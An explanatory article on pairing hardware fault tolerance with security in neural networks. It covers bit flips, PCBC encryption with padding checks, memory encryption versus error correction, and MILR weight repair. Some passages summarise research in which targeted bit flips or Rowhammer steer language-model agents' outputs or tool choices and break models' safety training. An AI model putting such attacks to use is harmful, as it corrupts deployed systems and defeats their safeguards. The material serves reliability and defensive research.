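# Combining fault tolerance and security protection in neural networks

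## Faults, attacks and the two kinds of protection

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and the computer combines with every input. While the network runs, the weights are in memory as ordinary bits, so changing those bits changes the network. Radiation, ageing circuits and low supply voltage can change them by accident. An attacker can change them on purpose, or leave them alone and tamper with the input.

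Fault tolerance keeps a system working when some of its hardware accidentally malfunctions. Security protection defends against attackers by keeping data secret, exposing tampering or making manipulation harder. The two disciplines developed largely separately, with different tests and different definitions of an acceptable failure. A network that steers a car or an aircraft may need both. Their mechanisms then share the same memory and chip, and sometimes the same training run, where they can help or interfere with each other.

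### Why the position of a bit matters

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction m, the mantissa. The value is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2²³) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, m = 0 and e = 126, since 0.5 = 1 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes m to 1 and the weight to about 0.50000006, an error far too small to matter. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e from 126 (01111110) to 254 (11111110) and the weight to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any sum that includes this weight is worthless because the other terms are negligible in comparison.

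Nearly all weights in a trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and the top exponent bit of every such weight is 0, so flipping that bit nearly always turns a 0 into a 1. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) counted flips in both directions for five image classifiers and found that every flip that did serious harm turned a 0 into a 1.

A bit flip has a more limited effect on a weight stored as an integer. Quantization stores weights as low-precision integers to save memory and time, usually by dividing each weight by a fixed step and rounding. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.0, the step is 1/127 and the weight 0.5 becomes the integer 64, or 01000000. In the standard signed format, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, so the weight goes from about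 0.504 to about −0.504. That is a large error for one weight, but the new value is within the range of the layer's other weights, and no single flip in this format can produce a value near 10³⁸.

Language models mostly use 16-bit floats, and the choice of format strongly affects how much a bit flip changes a value. The float16 format has a five-bit exponent, so flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits, like float32, so the same flip gives 1.7 × 10³⁸. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that language models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. In one of their tests, on yes-or-no questions with a small Microsoft model in float16, flipping the top exponent bit of an intermediate value cut accuracy to 63%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%.

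### Natural faults, deliberate faults and adversarial examples

A natural fault is an unintended hardware error. Some are transient, as when a particle strike flips one bit (a single-event upset) or several (a multiple-bit upset) without damaging the circuit. Others are permanent because a manufacturing defect or wear has left a cell stuck at 0 or 1. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate class of intermittent faults, which come from a lasting defect but appear only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads.

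The worst natural faults cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that no mechanism reports. Meta (2025) estimates its rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older radiation-type flips. It regularly affects training runs on thousands of chips. Tyagi and colleagues cite six unplanned interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training.

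Memory is more reliable than the rest of the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed a cluster of 1,168 NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) over two and a half years. Its error-correcting memory repaired single flipped bits automatically, double flips were rare, and memory ran over 30 times longer between errors than the other GPU hardware. Faults in computing circuits also look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) ran a large gate-level simulation of a GPU and found that single-bit flips made up only a minority of the bit-flip patterns. Most experiments inject a single flipped bit, which is probably a better model of faults in a memory cell than in an arithmetic unit.

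An attacker can also cause a fault deliberately, and it can leave exactly the same trace in memory as an accidental one. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by accessing nearby rows very often. The attacker typically needs to run a program on the victim's machine. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. It needs no hardware fault. In *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out that adversarial noise leaves the weights intact, while hardware faults can corrupt inputs, weights, intermediate values and the arithmetic itself. They therefore expect defences against adversarial inputs to carry over only partly to hardware faults.

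| | What changes | Who chooses the change | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient natural fault | One or a few bits, until the next write | Nobody | Rarely, at a rate engineers can estimate |
| Permanent natural fault | Whatever passes through the defective part | Nobody | Constantly, or whenever conditions trigger it |
| Deliberate fault | Bits within the attacker's reach, often weights | The attacker, within physical limits | Whenever the attacker has access |
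| Adversarial example | The input only | The attacker | On any input the attacker can supply |

### A random draw against a search

The column on who chooses matters most to a designer. Let f be a pattern of flipped bits, and let F(f) be 1 if that pattern gets past the protection and ruins the output, and 0 otherwise. Natural faults produce patterns at random, with probability p(f), so the chance that a natural fault causes a failure is the sum of p(f) × F(f) over all patterns. This sum can be tiny even when some patterns are fatal. If one fault in a million defeats the protection and a device suffers ten faults a year, it will fail on average once every 100,000 years, and the designer may reasonably decide that the protection is sufficient.

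Against an attacker, the probabilities no longer matter. The relevant quantity is the largest value of F(f) among the patterns that the attacker can produce. One fatal pattern makes that value 1, and the attacker will look for it. A fault injection campaign, the standard reliability experiment, inserts random faults over many trials and counts the outcomes. It estimates the sum well but gives very little information about the maximum.

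Hong and colleagues estimated that for about 42% of the weights in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, flipping the top exponent bit alone lowers the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Flipping one random bit in a random weight therefore does that much damage at least 1.3% of the time (42% divided by 32 bits). An attacker who can aim a single flip at the top exponent bit, but does not know which weight it belongs to, succeeds 42% of the time. An attacker who knows the model and can pick the exact bit succeeds every time with one flip.

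Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and found that, in most of them, roughly 40–50% of the weights were vulnerable to a single bit flip that cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Every classifier had at least one weight in which a single flip cut accuracy by over 90%. The share of vulnerable weights is near half because a common component called ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes many of the errors that start in negative weights. With a variant that lets negative values through, the share rose to 99%. All the flips were simulated, including those in the Rowhammer experiments, which used a database of real memory chips. The common view before 2019 was that networks tolerate damage to their weights. In one earlier experiment, which Hong and colleagues cite, randomly corrupting 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

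The same study found no vulnerable weights in a small digit-recognition network after quantization to 8 bits, but it flipped only one bit at a time. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched for bits that do the most damage together. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in a quantized ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among a thousand classes. A hundred random flips in the same network lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so random testing is very unlikely to hit the combination that a search finds.

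Random trials sometimes hit a fatal bit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small 8-bit language model, in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of being flipped. Most trials barely affected the model, but 26 wrecked it. Replaying the flips from representative failures one by one revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone. A reliability engineer would record a 5.2% failure rate at a very high error rate, while an attacker could use the same results to choose which bits to flip.

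In larger language models, too, chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. Huang and colleagues injected one random flip per trial into three models on 13 tasks, and average accuracy fell by at most about five points. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that 62 of the 64 bits picked by one search method in Mistral-7B could each cut accuracy by half or more when flipped alone, though Gemma-2-2B held up much better. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, changed a model's answers to selected prompts with fewer than 50 flips and little effect on other prompts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, used flips to steer an agent's final output or its choice of tool.

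These studies assume an attacker who knows the weights and can flip exactly the right bits. Real hardware does not always allow this, but *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists Rowhammer attacks that have degraded networks in ordinary memory, planted a backdoor with one bit flip and broken the safety training of language models in GPU memory. It also reports a related weakness in the cached text that a server shares between users. The maintainers of the serving software vLLM declined to patch it because they thought the threat implausible in current deployments.

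### The main mechanisms

The most widespread reliability mechanism is the error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware locate and repair a small number of flips. The usual version, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per memory word and detects two, but three or more can go undetected or cause a false repair. Redundancy repeats the work and compares the results. Triple modular redundancy keeps three copies and takes the majority value. This requires about three times the resources, so designers often triple only the most sensitive layers. Huang and colleagues repeated only the generation of the first output token, which caught 82% of the damaging faults in their test and delayed that token by about 3%.

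Range limits cut off values too large to be genuine. When Hong and colleagues capped the intermediate values of AlexNet, an older image classifier, at a fixed level, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%, but accuracy dropped from 57% to 40%. A cap fitted to the largest value normally seen in each layer kept the full accuracy and left 5% of the weights vulnerable. Fault-aware training simulates hardware faults while the network learns so that the finished weights tolerate them, but its success depends on how well the designer predicts which faults will occur.

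Security mechanisms are designed around a secret or an opponent. Encryption turns data into ciphertext that is useless without a key, which protects the weights as property and hides from an attacker which bits matter. It does not by itself stop anyone from flipping ciphertext bits, and how far the damage spreads after decryption depends on the cipher's mode of operation, the rule for handling data longer than one block. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the system computes from the data with a secret key and checks again later. An attacker who alters the data without the key can only guess the matching tag, with a chance of one in 2⁶⁴ for a good 64-bit tag. A MAC cannot repair the data, and a failed check does not show whether radiation flipped a bit or an attacker forged the data.

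Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Side-channel defences protect against information leaking through power use, timing or other physical behaviour. They keep these measurements from depending on the secret, for instance by splitting a secret value into random parts or by making every operation take the same time.

### Four ways two mechanisms can relate

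Combining a reliability mechanism and a security mechanism in one system can have four outcomes. One mechanism may do both jobs. A range limit nearly does this, since it cuts off an absurdly large value whether a cosmic ray or an attacker produced it, although an attacker can still look for harmful flips that stay under the limit. The two may complement each other, with each covering failures that the other misses. One may weaken the other, which then performs measurably worse than it did alone, for example by repairing fewer errors or letting the network lose more accuracy under the same faults. Or the two may be independent, in which case each works as well as it did alone and the system carries the overhead of both.

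Telling these apart requires measuring each mechanism alone and both together, under random faults and under faults chosen by an attacker. Researchers cannot use random faults to show that an error-correcting code also stops an attacker, or adversarial inputs to show what happens when a memory cell fails. The order of the mechanisms also matters, because a code applied before encryption works on different bits from one applied afterwards.

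## Encrypting stored weights as a way to detect faults

Companies encrypt a network's weights mainly to stop others from copying them. Training is expensive, and a device sold to the public often keeps its weights in flash or other non-volatile memory (which holds data without power), where anyone who opens the chip can read them. Encryption can also make hardware faults easier to detect, because with some modes of operation, one flipped bit in the stored ciphertext becomes a long run of wrong bits after decryption.

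In *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms*, Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues (2021) tested whether a designer who already encrypts the weights can use this effect to detect natural faults with almost no extra overhead. The idea came from the group's work on encrypted program code, where decryption alone exposed 81.5% to 93.5% of single bit flips, according to *Evaluating Data Encryption Effects on the Resilience of an Artificial Neural Network* (Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2020). The processor often cannot execute a scrambled instruction, so the program stops with an error.

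Weights have no such built-in error signal, because almost any string of bits is a valid number. The exception is NaN ("not a number"), a floating-point value that represents the result of an invalid operation such as infinity minus infinity. A 64-bit float is NaN when all 11 exponent bits are 1 and the mantissa is not zero, which happens in about one in 2,048 random bit strings. A scrambled weight is therefore nearly always an ordinary number with the wrong value. To detect scrambled weights, the group used the padding at the end of the encrypted file, which most software discards.

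### How far one flipped bit spreads

AES, the standard block cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits, enough for two 64-bit weights or four 32-bit ones. E(X) and D(X) denote the encryption and decryption of a block X under the secret key. Changing a single input bit of either function changes about half of the output bits, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key.

A mode of operation links the blocks with XOR (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A wrong bit in the input to XOR changes only the output bit at the same position. How far a fault spreads therefore depends on whether the flipped bit passes through E or D on its way to the plaintext.

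The study covers five modes. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2001) defines four of them for the US standards institute NIST. *The use of Encryption in Kerberos for Network Authentication* (Kohl, 1990) describes how the designers of Kerberos, a network login system from MIT, devised the fifth, PCBC, for their own use. In the table, Pᵢ is the i-th block of plaintext and Cᵢ the i-th block of ciphertext. For the first block, a starting value takes the place of the previous block.

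| Mode | Decryption rule | Effect of one flipped bit in Cᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Counter (CTR) | Pᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ E(Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is a counter | One wrong bit in Pᵢ |
| Output feedback (OFB) | Pᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Oᵢ, where Oᵢ = E(Oᵢ₋₁) | One wrong bit in Pᵢ |
| Cipher block chaining (CBC) | Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ | Random errors throughout Pᵢ, one wrong bit in Pᵢ₊₁ |
| Cipher feedback (CFB) | Pᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ E(Cᵢ₋₁) | One wrong bit in Pᵢ, random errors throughout Pᵢ₊₁ |
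| Propagating CBC (PCBC) | Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Pᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ | Random errors in Pᵢ and in every later block |

In CTR and OFB modes, AES generates a stream of pseudo-random bits from a counter or a starting value, and the decryption module XORs that stream with the stored data. Because AES never processes the ciphertext, a flipped bit in memory flips only one bit of one weight, as it would without encryption.

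In CBC, the flipped bit passes through D and corrupts its whole block. The same ciphertext block is also XORed into the next block during decryption, so one bit there is wrong too, but later blocks are unaffected. In CFB, the flip changes one bit in its own block and corrupts the whole of the next block.

The PCBC rule includes the previous plaintext block, so an error in one block carries into the next. Let δ be a 128-bit string with a single 1 at the flipped position, so that the damaged block is Cᵢ ⊕ δ. Decrypting it gives Pᵢ ⊕ R, where R = D(Cᵢ ⊕ δ) ⊕ D(Cᵢ) is a pseudo-random pattern. The next block is computed using both the wrong plaintext and the wrong ciphertext, so its error is R ⊕ δ. Every later block up to the end of the file has the same error, because the ciphertext block before it is correct and the plaintext block before it has error R ⊕ δ.

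### What a padding check adds

CBC and PCBC can only process whole blocks, so the software pads the last one before encrypting. Under the common PKCS #7 standard, if the data falls n bytes short of a full block, the software appends n bytes that each hold the number n. In an example from Deligiannis and colleagues, a 100-byte message fills six 16-byte blocks and leaves four bytes over, so the software adds 12 bytes, each with the value 12. After decryption, it reads the 12 in the last byte and removes 12 bytes.

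Only the last byte is needed for this, so the other 11 are redundant and a program can compare them with it. If any of them differs, the final block has been corrupted. The check takes a few comparisons and no extra storage, since the padding is already there.

The padding check is useful only if faults change the padding. In CTR and OFB modes, a bit flip does this only if it lands on the padding itself. In CBC and CFB, the flip has to fall in one of the last two blocks. In PCBC, a flip anywhere in the file changes the final block, so the check covers all the weights.

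### The fault injection experiments

The group tested two small networks. The first assigns points in a plane to three classes. It has 283 weights, stored as 64-bit floats, and misclassifies 1.33% of its test points. The second, a variant of the early image classifier LeNet-5, has 3,275,104 weights and was trained to recognise handwritten digits.

For each network, the researchers encrypted the weights in each of the five modes, flipped bits chosen uniformly at random in the ciphertext, decrypted the result and ran the network on its test set. They also flipped bits in unencrypted weights as a baseline. Each experiment consisted of 3,454 injections for the small network or 4,145 for LeNet, enough for a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. They flipped one bit per injection in some experiments and 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 in the others.

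A fault counted as detected if the padding check failed or if a NaN triggered a software exception. Otherwise the researchers compared the network's classifications with those of a fault-free run. If any differed, the fault was a silent data corruption, and if none did, it was safe. Cantoro and colleagues give the full breakdown for single flips in the small network:

| Encryption | Silent corruption, padding unchecked | Silent corruption, padding checked | Detected, padding checked |
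|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – | – |
| CTR | 21.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| OFB | 22% | 22% | 1.4% |
| CBC | 98% | 98.2% | 1.2% |
| CFB | 97.4% | 96.4% | 1.8% |
| PCBC | 92.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Without encryption, about three quarters of the flips did no harm, which is unsurprising because 52 of a weight's 64 bits belong to the mantissa. CTR and OFB barely changed this proportion. CBC and CFB made many more flips harmful, because they turn a flip in a harmless mantissa bit into random values for two whole weights. A random exponent has its top bit set half of the time, which makes the weight at least 2 in magnitude and usually extremely large. Encrypting in CBC thus quadrupled the rate of silent corruption. The padding check barely helped, because the file has 142 blocks and a flip in CBC disturbs the padding only if it lands in the last block or, about half of the time, in the one before.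 This should happen in roughly 1% of injections, close to the 1.2% that Cantoro and colleagues measured.

PCBC without the padding check was almost as harmful as CBC. With the check, it detected 99.4% of single flips, and silent corruption fell to 0.6%, far below the unencrypted baseline. The modes therefore relate to fault tolerance in three of the possible ways: CTR and OFB are independent of it, CBC and CFB weaken it, and PCBC with the padding check provides both secrecy and fault detection.

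The results for LeNet followed the same pattern. CTR and OFB made no notable difference, CBC and CFB produced many silent corruptions, and PCBC with the padding check detected 99.9% of single flips. However, without the padding check, PCBC exposed far more flips through NaN exceptions in LeNet (75.5%) than in the small network (0.8%).

Deligiannis and colleagues suggest that network size explains this. A flip in PCBC corrupts far more weights in LeNet than in the small network, which has only 283. Some of the corrupted weights in LeNet are therefore likely to become huge, and the many multiplications and additions that follow can push the values to infinity and then to NaN. The activation function probably contributes too, since LeNet uses ReLU, which lets large positive values through, while the small network applies a sigmoid after each layer, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

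With 10 to 500 flips per injection, PCBC with the padding check kept detection close to 100% on both networks. The other modes also improved in the small network when the software checked the padding. This is partly because the small network has only 142 blocks, so 500 flips average three or four per block and usually disturb the last one. Scattered flips model the errors that build up over years in flash memory better than they model a single particle strike, which damages neighbouring cells. PCBC with a padding check should detect both equally well, because its detection does not depend on where the flips occur.

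The 99.4% detection rate is not the share of failures prevented, because three quarters of the single flips in the unencrypted small network changed no classification. Under PCBC, nearly all of those harmless flips stop the device until it can load a clean copy of the weights. This suits a car that can hand control back to the driver and has a spare copy in memory, but not a device that must keep running. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, CTR with an ordinary checksum over the weights. A 32-bit checksum takes four bytes and misses about one random corruption in four billion, and under CTR a harmless flip stays harmless if the system keeps running.

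### How often the padding check misses a fault

The papers do not explain why PCBC stopped short of 100%. A short calculation that is not in them accounts for most of the gap. After a flip anywhere in the file, the final block is wrong by a pseudo-random pattern, so the check in effect receives 16 random bytes. A checker that accepts any well-formed padding will pass them if the last byte is 1, or if the last two bytes are both 2, or the last three are all 3, and so on up to sixteen bytes of 16. The chance of this is

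1/256 + 1/256² + 1/256³ + … + 1/256¹⁶ ≈ 1/255 ≈ 0.39%

Nearly all of it comes from the first term. A last byte of 1 means the padding is one byte long, so there are no other padding bytes to check. The software then removes one byte, accepts the file and runs the network with corrupted weights.

The calculation predicts a detection rate of 99.6% for the small network, where NaN exceptions are too rare to help. The measured rate was 99.4%. Over 3,454 injections, that is about 21 misses instead of the predicted 14, a difference that chance could just about explain. For LeNet, NaN exceptions also catch some of the faults that the padding check misses. If they catch 75.5% of these, the same share as for faults in general, then 0.39% × 24.5%, or about 0.1%, of faults escape both checks. That gives a detection rate of 99.9%, which matches the measured rate.

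The number of flipped bits does not affect the calculation, because ten flips or 500 also leave a random-looking final block. This explains why the detection rate hardly changed as the number rose. Deligiannis and colleagues expect larger networks to behave like LeNet. For the padding check, this follows from the rule for PCBC, which does not depend on network size, but the contribution from NaN exceptions will vary between networks.

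Most of the remaining misses are easy to avoid, because the number of weights in a device's network is normally known and determines what the padding should be. The small network takes up 283 × 8 = 2,264 bytes, which is 141 full blocks and half of another, so its padding must be eight bytes, each with the value 8. A checker that accepts only this padding would miss about one random fault in 2⁶⁴. The gain depends on the length of the file. If the weights leave room for only one byte of padding, the miss rate stays at one in 256 unless the designer adds a fixed block of known values at the end.

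### What PCBC costs

The padding check detects an error but does not locate it. Every weight after the flipped bit is unusable, which on average is half of the network. The decryption module could in principle flip each ciphertext bit in turn until the padding was correct, but this works only for a single flipped bit and a strict check. With ten flipped bits, there are too many combinations to try. A conventional error-correcting code on the ciphertext would be more practical, because it repairs small errors before decryption can spread them and the padding check can catch the rest. Correction must come before decryption, since a code applied afterward would have to repair half a block of wrong bits or more. The same problem arises with AES-XTS, the mode that many processors use to encrypt their main memory.

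PCBC also rules out random access. Decrypting block i requires the plaintext of block i − 1, which requires the block before that, back to the start of the file. The module therefore cannot decrypt a single layer from the middle of the file or split the work among parallel circuits. CTR allows both, and Dworkin notes that CBC decryption can also run in parallel. With PCBC, the module also cannot check even the first weight until it has decrypted the last block, so a device that begins computing while the file is still loading uses unchecked weights.

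These drawbacks are not serious for LeNet, which has a few million weights that a device loads once at start-up, but they would be for a language model with billions of weights. A designer could divide such a model into pieces and encrypt each separately with its own padding, which would confine the damage to one piece and restore a coarse form of random access. Each piece would need at most 16 extra bytes. None of the three papers tests this arrangement.

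### Whether encryption also stops an attacker

Encryption hides from an attacker which bits would do the most damage if changed, but it does not prevent changes to the ciphertext. The possible effects of such a change depend on the encryption mode.

In CTR and OFB, flipping a ciphertext bit flips the plaintext bit at the same position. The attacker does not know the weights' values but usually knows their number format, and so knows where each weight's top exponent bit lies. Hong and colleagues estimated a 42% success rate for an attacker who can aim at that bit in VGG16 but cannot choose the weight, and neither mode reduces that rate. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023), a draft review for NIST, lists this weakness among the reasons CTR and OFB provide no integrity, meaning no assurance that the data is unaltered.

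PCBC denies the attacker this precision, since any flip scrambles at least a whole block. It has a different flaw, which Kohl described in the context of Kerberos. If two blocks of PCBC ciphertext change places, every block after them still decrypts correctly. The reason becomes clear from the quantity that each block passes on to the next, Sᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ. In this notation the decryption rule is Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Sᵢ₋₁. XORing both sides with Cᵢ gives

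Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ

So Sᵢ is the starting value XORed with one term, D(C) ⊕ C, for each ciphertext block C up to and including Cᵢ. The order of the XORs does not affect the result. If adjacent blocks Cᵢ and Cᵢ₊₁ are swapped, the module has still processed the same two terms by the time it reaches block i + 2, so Sᵢ₊₁ is correct and the rest of the file, including the padding, decrypts correctly.

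The two exchanged blocks decrypt to garbage, which ruins eight weights if each takes 32 bits. Everything between the blocks decrypts to garbage too, so an attacker who can write to the memory could exchange two distant blocks and destroy almost the whole network without knowing the key. The padding check misses one in 255 random faults, but it would miss this change every time. A fault injection campaign would never reveal the problem, because random bit flips do not exchange blocks.

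Even an attacker who did not know about the flaw could get past a lenient padding check by trial and error. Each random alteration has a one in 255 chance of being accepted, so a few hundred attempts would usually be enough, if the device allows that many.

The Kerberos designers had used PCBC for much the same reason as Deligiannis and colleagues. They wanted to encrypt the data and detect errors in a single pass, and they relied on predictable content at the end of each message to reveal any change. After the flaw came to light, they planned version 5 around CBC with a separate checksum. Clifford Neuman, one of the designers, wrote in *Propagating CBC mode* (1994) that this was "how we should have done it in V4".

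Small repairs to PCBC have not worked well. One variant replaces an XOR with ordinary addition so that the effects of swapping blocks no longer cancel out. Mitchell, in *Cryptanalysis of Two Variants of PCBC Mode when used for Message Integrity*, showed that an attacker who knows as few as three consecutive plaintext blocks can still forge a message that passes the final check. The number of simple operations required grows as 2 to the power of half the block length, reaching about 2⁶⁴ for AES. Mitchell concludes that nearly any version of PCBC is probably unsafe for protecting integrity, whatever redundancy the sender adds.

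The padding check may even weaken secrecy. Several internet protocols that used CBC let outsiders see padding errors. Attackers could work out the plaintext by submitting many altered messages and noting which ones failed, a method known as a padding oracle attack. The attacker must be able to feed the device altered ciphertext repeatedly and see whether the padding check fails. Someone with physical access to a chip's external memory might manage both. The experiments on neural networks did not examine this risk, but a designer who adds a padding check for reliability should keep its result hidden.

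Deligiannis and colleagues study only natural faults and do not claim to stop such attacks. They write that encryption alone cannot detect every corruption of memory, and for that they point to authenticated encryption, which combines encryption with a cryptographic integrity check. A two-page summary, *Improving the Fault Resilience of Neural Network Applications Through Security Mechanisms* (Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues, 2022), lists integrity and a wider range of networks as work in progress. Within these limits, a designer who already has to encrypt the weights of a small network, and who worries more about radiation and ageing than about tampering, can add fault detection with almost no extra overhead by choosing PCBC and checking the padding.

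The restriction is easy to overlook because one naturally expects damaged ciphertext to decrypt to obvious nonsense. Mouha and Dworkin describe how an early version of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, relied on this assumption when it combined CBC or CFB with a simple checksum. Attackers found a way to insert data that passed the checksum, and the patch meant to detect such insertions introduced a worse vulnerability. Mouha and Dworkin recommend never using the standard encryption modes without a separate cryptographic integrity mechanism such as a MAC. TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, no longer permits encryption without one. Some hardware designers have followed the same principle for neural networks. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* presents a chip designed from the start to handle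 deliberate faults, with lightweight cryptographic checks for errors in the stored model.

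## When memory encryption defeats error correction

PCBC suits a file that a device decrypts once, from beginning to end. A processor reads its main memory in small pieces and in any order, so it needs a mode that decrypts each block separately. With the usual choice, AES-XTS, one flipped bit in memory corrupts a single 128-bit block. That is far less damage than in PCBC, but still too much for an ordinary error-correcting code to repair, so the code helps only if the processor applies it before decryption.

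Cloud providers use memory encryption widely. A customer's neural network runs in a virtual machine on a server shared with other customers. The hypervisor, the provider's program that manages the virtual machines, could normally read the network's weights directly from memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) prevent this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes AMD's design, in which an AES engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

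Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, distinguish ciphertext space, the data as the memory chips hold it, from plaintext space, the same data after decryption. Errors look very different in the two spaces. MILR repairs a network's weights in plaintext space, where ordinary error-correcting codes fail.

### How one wrong bit becomes 64

AES-XTS performs two AES calculations for each 16-byte block, as Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, describe. One encrypts the block's memory address under a separate key and adjusts the result for the block's position within its 64-byte line, the unit in which processors read memory. This gives a 128-bit value T, called the tweak. The other calculation processes the data. With E and D again standing for AES encryption and decryption, the rules are

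C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T and P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Because T depends on the address, identical weights at two addresses encrypt to different ciphertexts, and a block that an attacker moves elsewhere decrypts to garbage. No block depends on its neighbours, so the processor can decrypt any block alone.

A flipped bit in the ciphertext C passes through the decryption function D, as in CBC, and leaves about 64 of the block's 128 decrypted bits wrong. If the block holds four 32-bit weights, each has about 16 wrong bits. If the weights are 16-bit, the same flip corrupts all eight in the block.

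Without encryption, a random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of hitting the dangerous top exponent bit. With AES-XTS, a flip in the encrypted data makes that bit effectively random in all four weights of the decrypted block. The chance that it is 1 in at least one of them is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, so AES-XTS, like CBC, makes a flip far more likely to do harm.

### Why the order matters

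In the safe order, the memory controller encrypts the data and then computes the ECC's check bits over the ciphertext. When it reads the data back, it repairs any single flipped bit in the ciphertext before decrypting it.

If the check bits instead cover the plaintext, the controller has to decrypt before checking, and each garbled word then has about 16 wrong bits. The comparison code in the MILR experiments is a SECDED code that adds seven check bits to each 32-bit word. It can restore a garbled word only if decryption leaves at most one bit wrong, a chance of 33 in 2³², or about one in 130 million. Because 39 of the 128 possible check results mean "one flipped bit", the code would also miscorrect about three garbled words in ten and report success. Ponader and colleagues trace the failure to ordinary ECC's assumptions that errors strike bits at random and that several errors in one word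 are rare, neither of which holds in plaintext space.

Correcting errors before decrypting is safe but slower, because decryption has to wait for the error check. *Memory controller with parallel error checking and decryption*, an Amazon patent (Avron, Habusha and colleagues, 2020), describes this order as the normal one and proposes a faster version. Its controller starts the error check and decryption at the same time, since most reads contain no error. If the check finds an error, the controller discards the decrypted result, corrects the ciphertext and decrypts again. The time saved matters because encryption already slows memory access. Wang and colleagues measured about 10 nanoseconds of extra delay per access on an Intel server processor with encryption switched on.

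Even with the right order, some errors get through. A word may contain more flips than the code can handle, and some small embedded devices have no ECC. A software bug can also let an attacker overwrite weights from inside the virtual machine. The memory controller treats that as a normal write and computes valid check bits for the wrong values.

### Solving for damaged weights

MILR uses the equation that links a layer's input, weights and output. A system that stores a known input and the correct output for it can test whether the weights still produce that output and, if they do not, solve for the weights that would.

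A tiny example shows the principle. Suppose that a layer has two weights, b₁ and b₂, and that the stored inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) should give 1 and 1.75. Then

b₁ + 2b₂ = 1 and 3b₁ + b₂ = 1.75

and the only solution is b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.25. What the damaged memory now contains makes no difference. With only one of the two equations, infinitely many pairs of weights would fit.

In a dense layer, where every input value feeds every output value, M inputs of N numbers each form a matrix A. The weights form an N × P matrix B, and the outputs are

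C = A × B

where C has M rows and P columns. Each column of B contains N unknown weights, and the corresponding column of C supplies M equations for them. The system can therefore solve for the weights only if M ≥ N. When M = N, the solution is B = A⁻¹C. If there are too few rows, MILR adds rows of pseudo-random numbers. It can regenerate these from a short seed, so it has to store only their outputs.

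If the weights are intact and P ≥ N, the system can also use the same equation to recover a layer's input from its output, as A = CB⁻¹. This lets several layers share stored values, called checkpoints. For example, three layers f, g and h might run in sequence, with checkpoints at the input of f, the input of h and the output of h. If f is damaged, the system runs the checkpoint at h's input backwards through g to find f's correct output, and then solves for f's weights. If g is damaged, it runs the first checkpoint forwards through f to find g's input. If both are damaged, each calculation passes through wrong weights and the repair fails. MILR can therefore fully repair at most one faulty layer between two neighbouring checkpoints, although any number of weights in that layer may be wrong.

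Some layers lose information and cannot run backwards. A pooling layer, for example, may keep only the largest value in each small region of an image, so MILR stores a checkpoint before it. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also loses information, but it has no weights. MILR leaves it out both when creating checkpoints and when using them.

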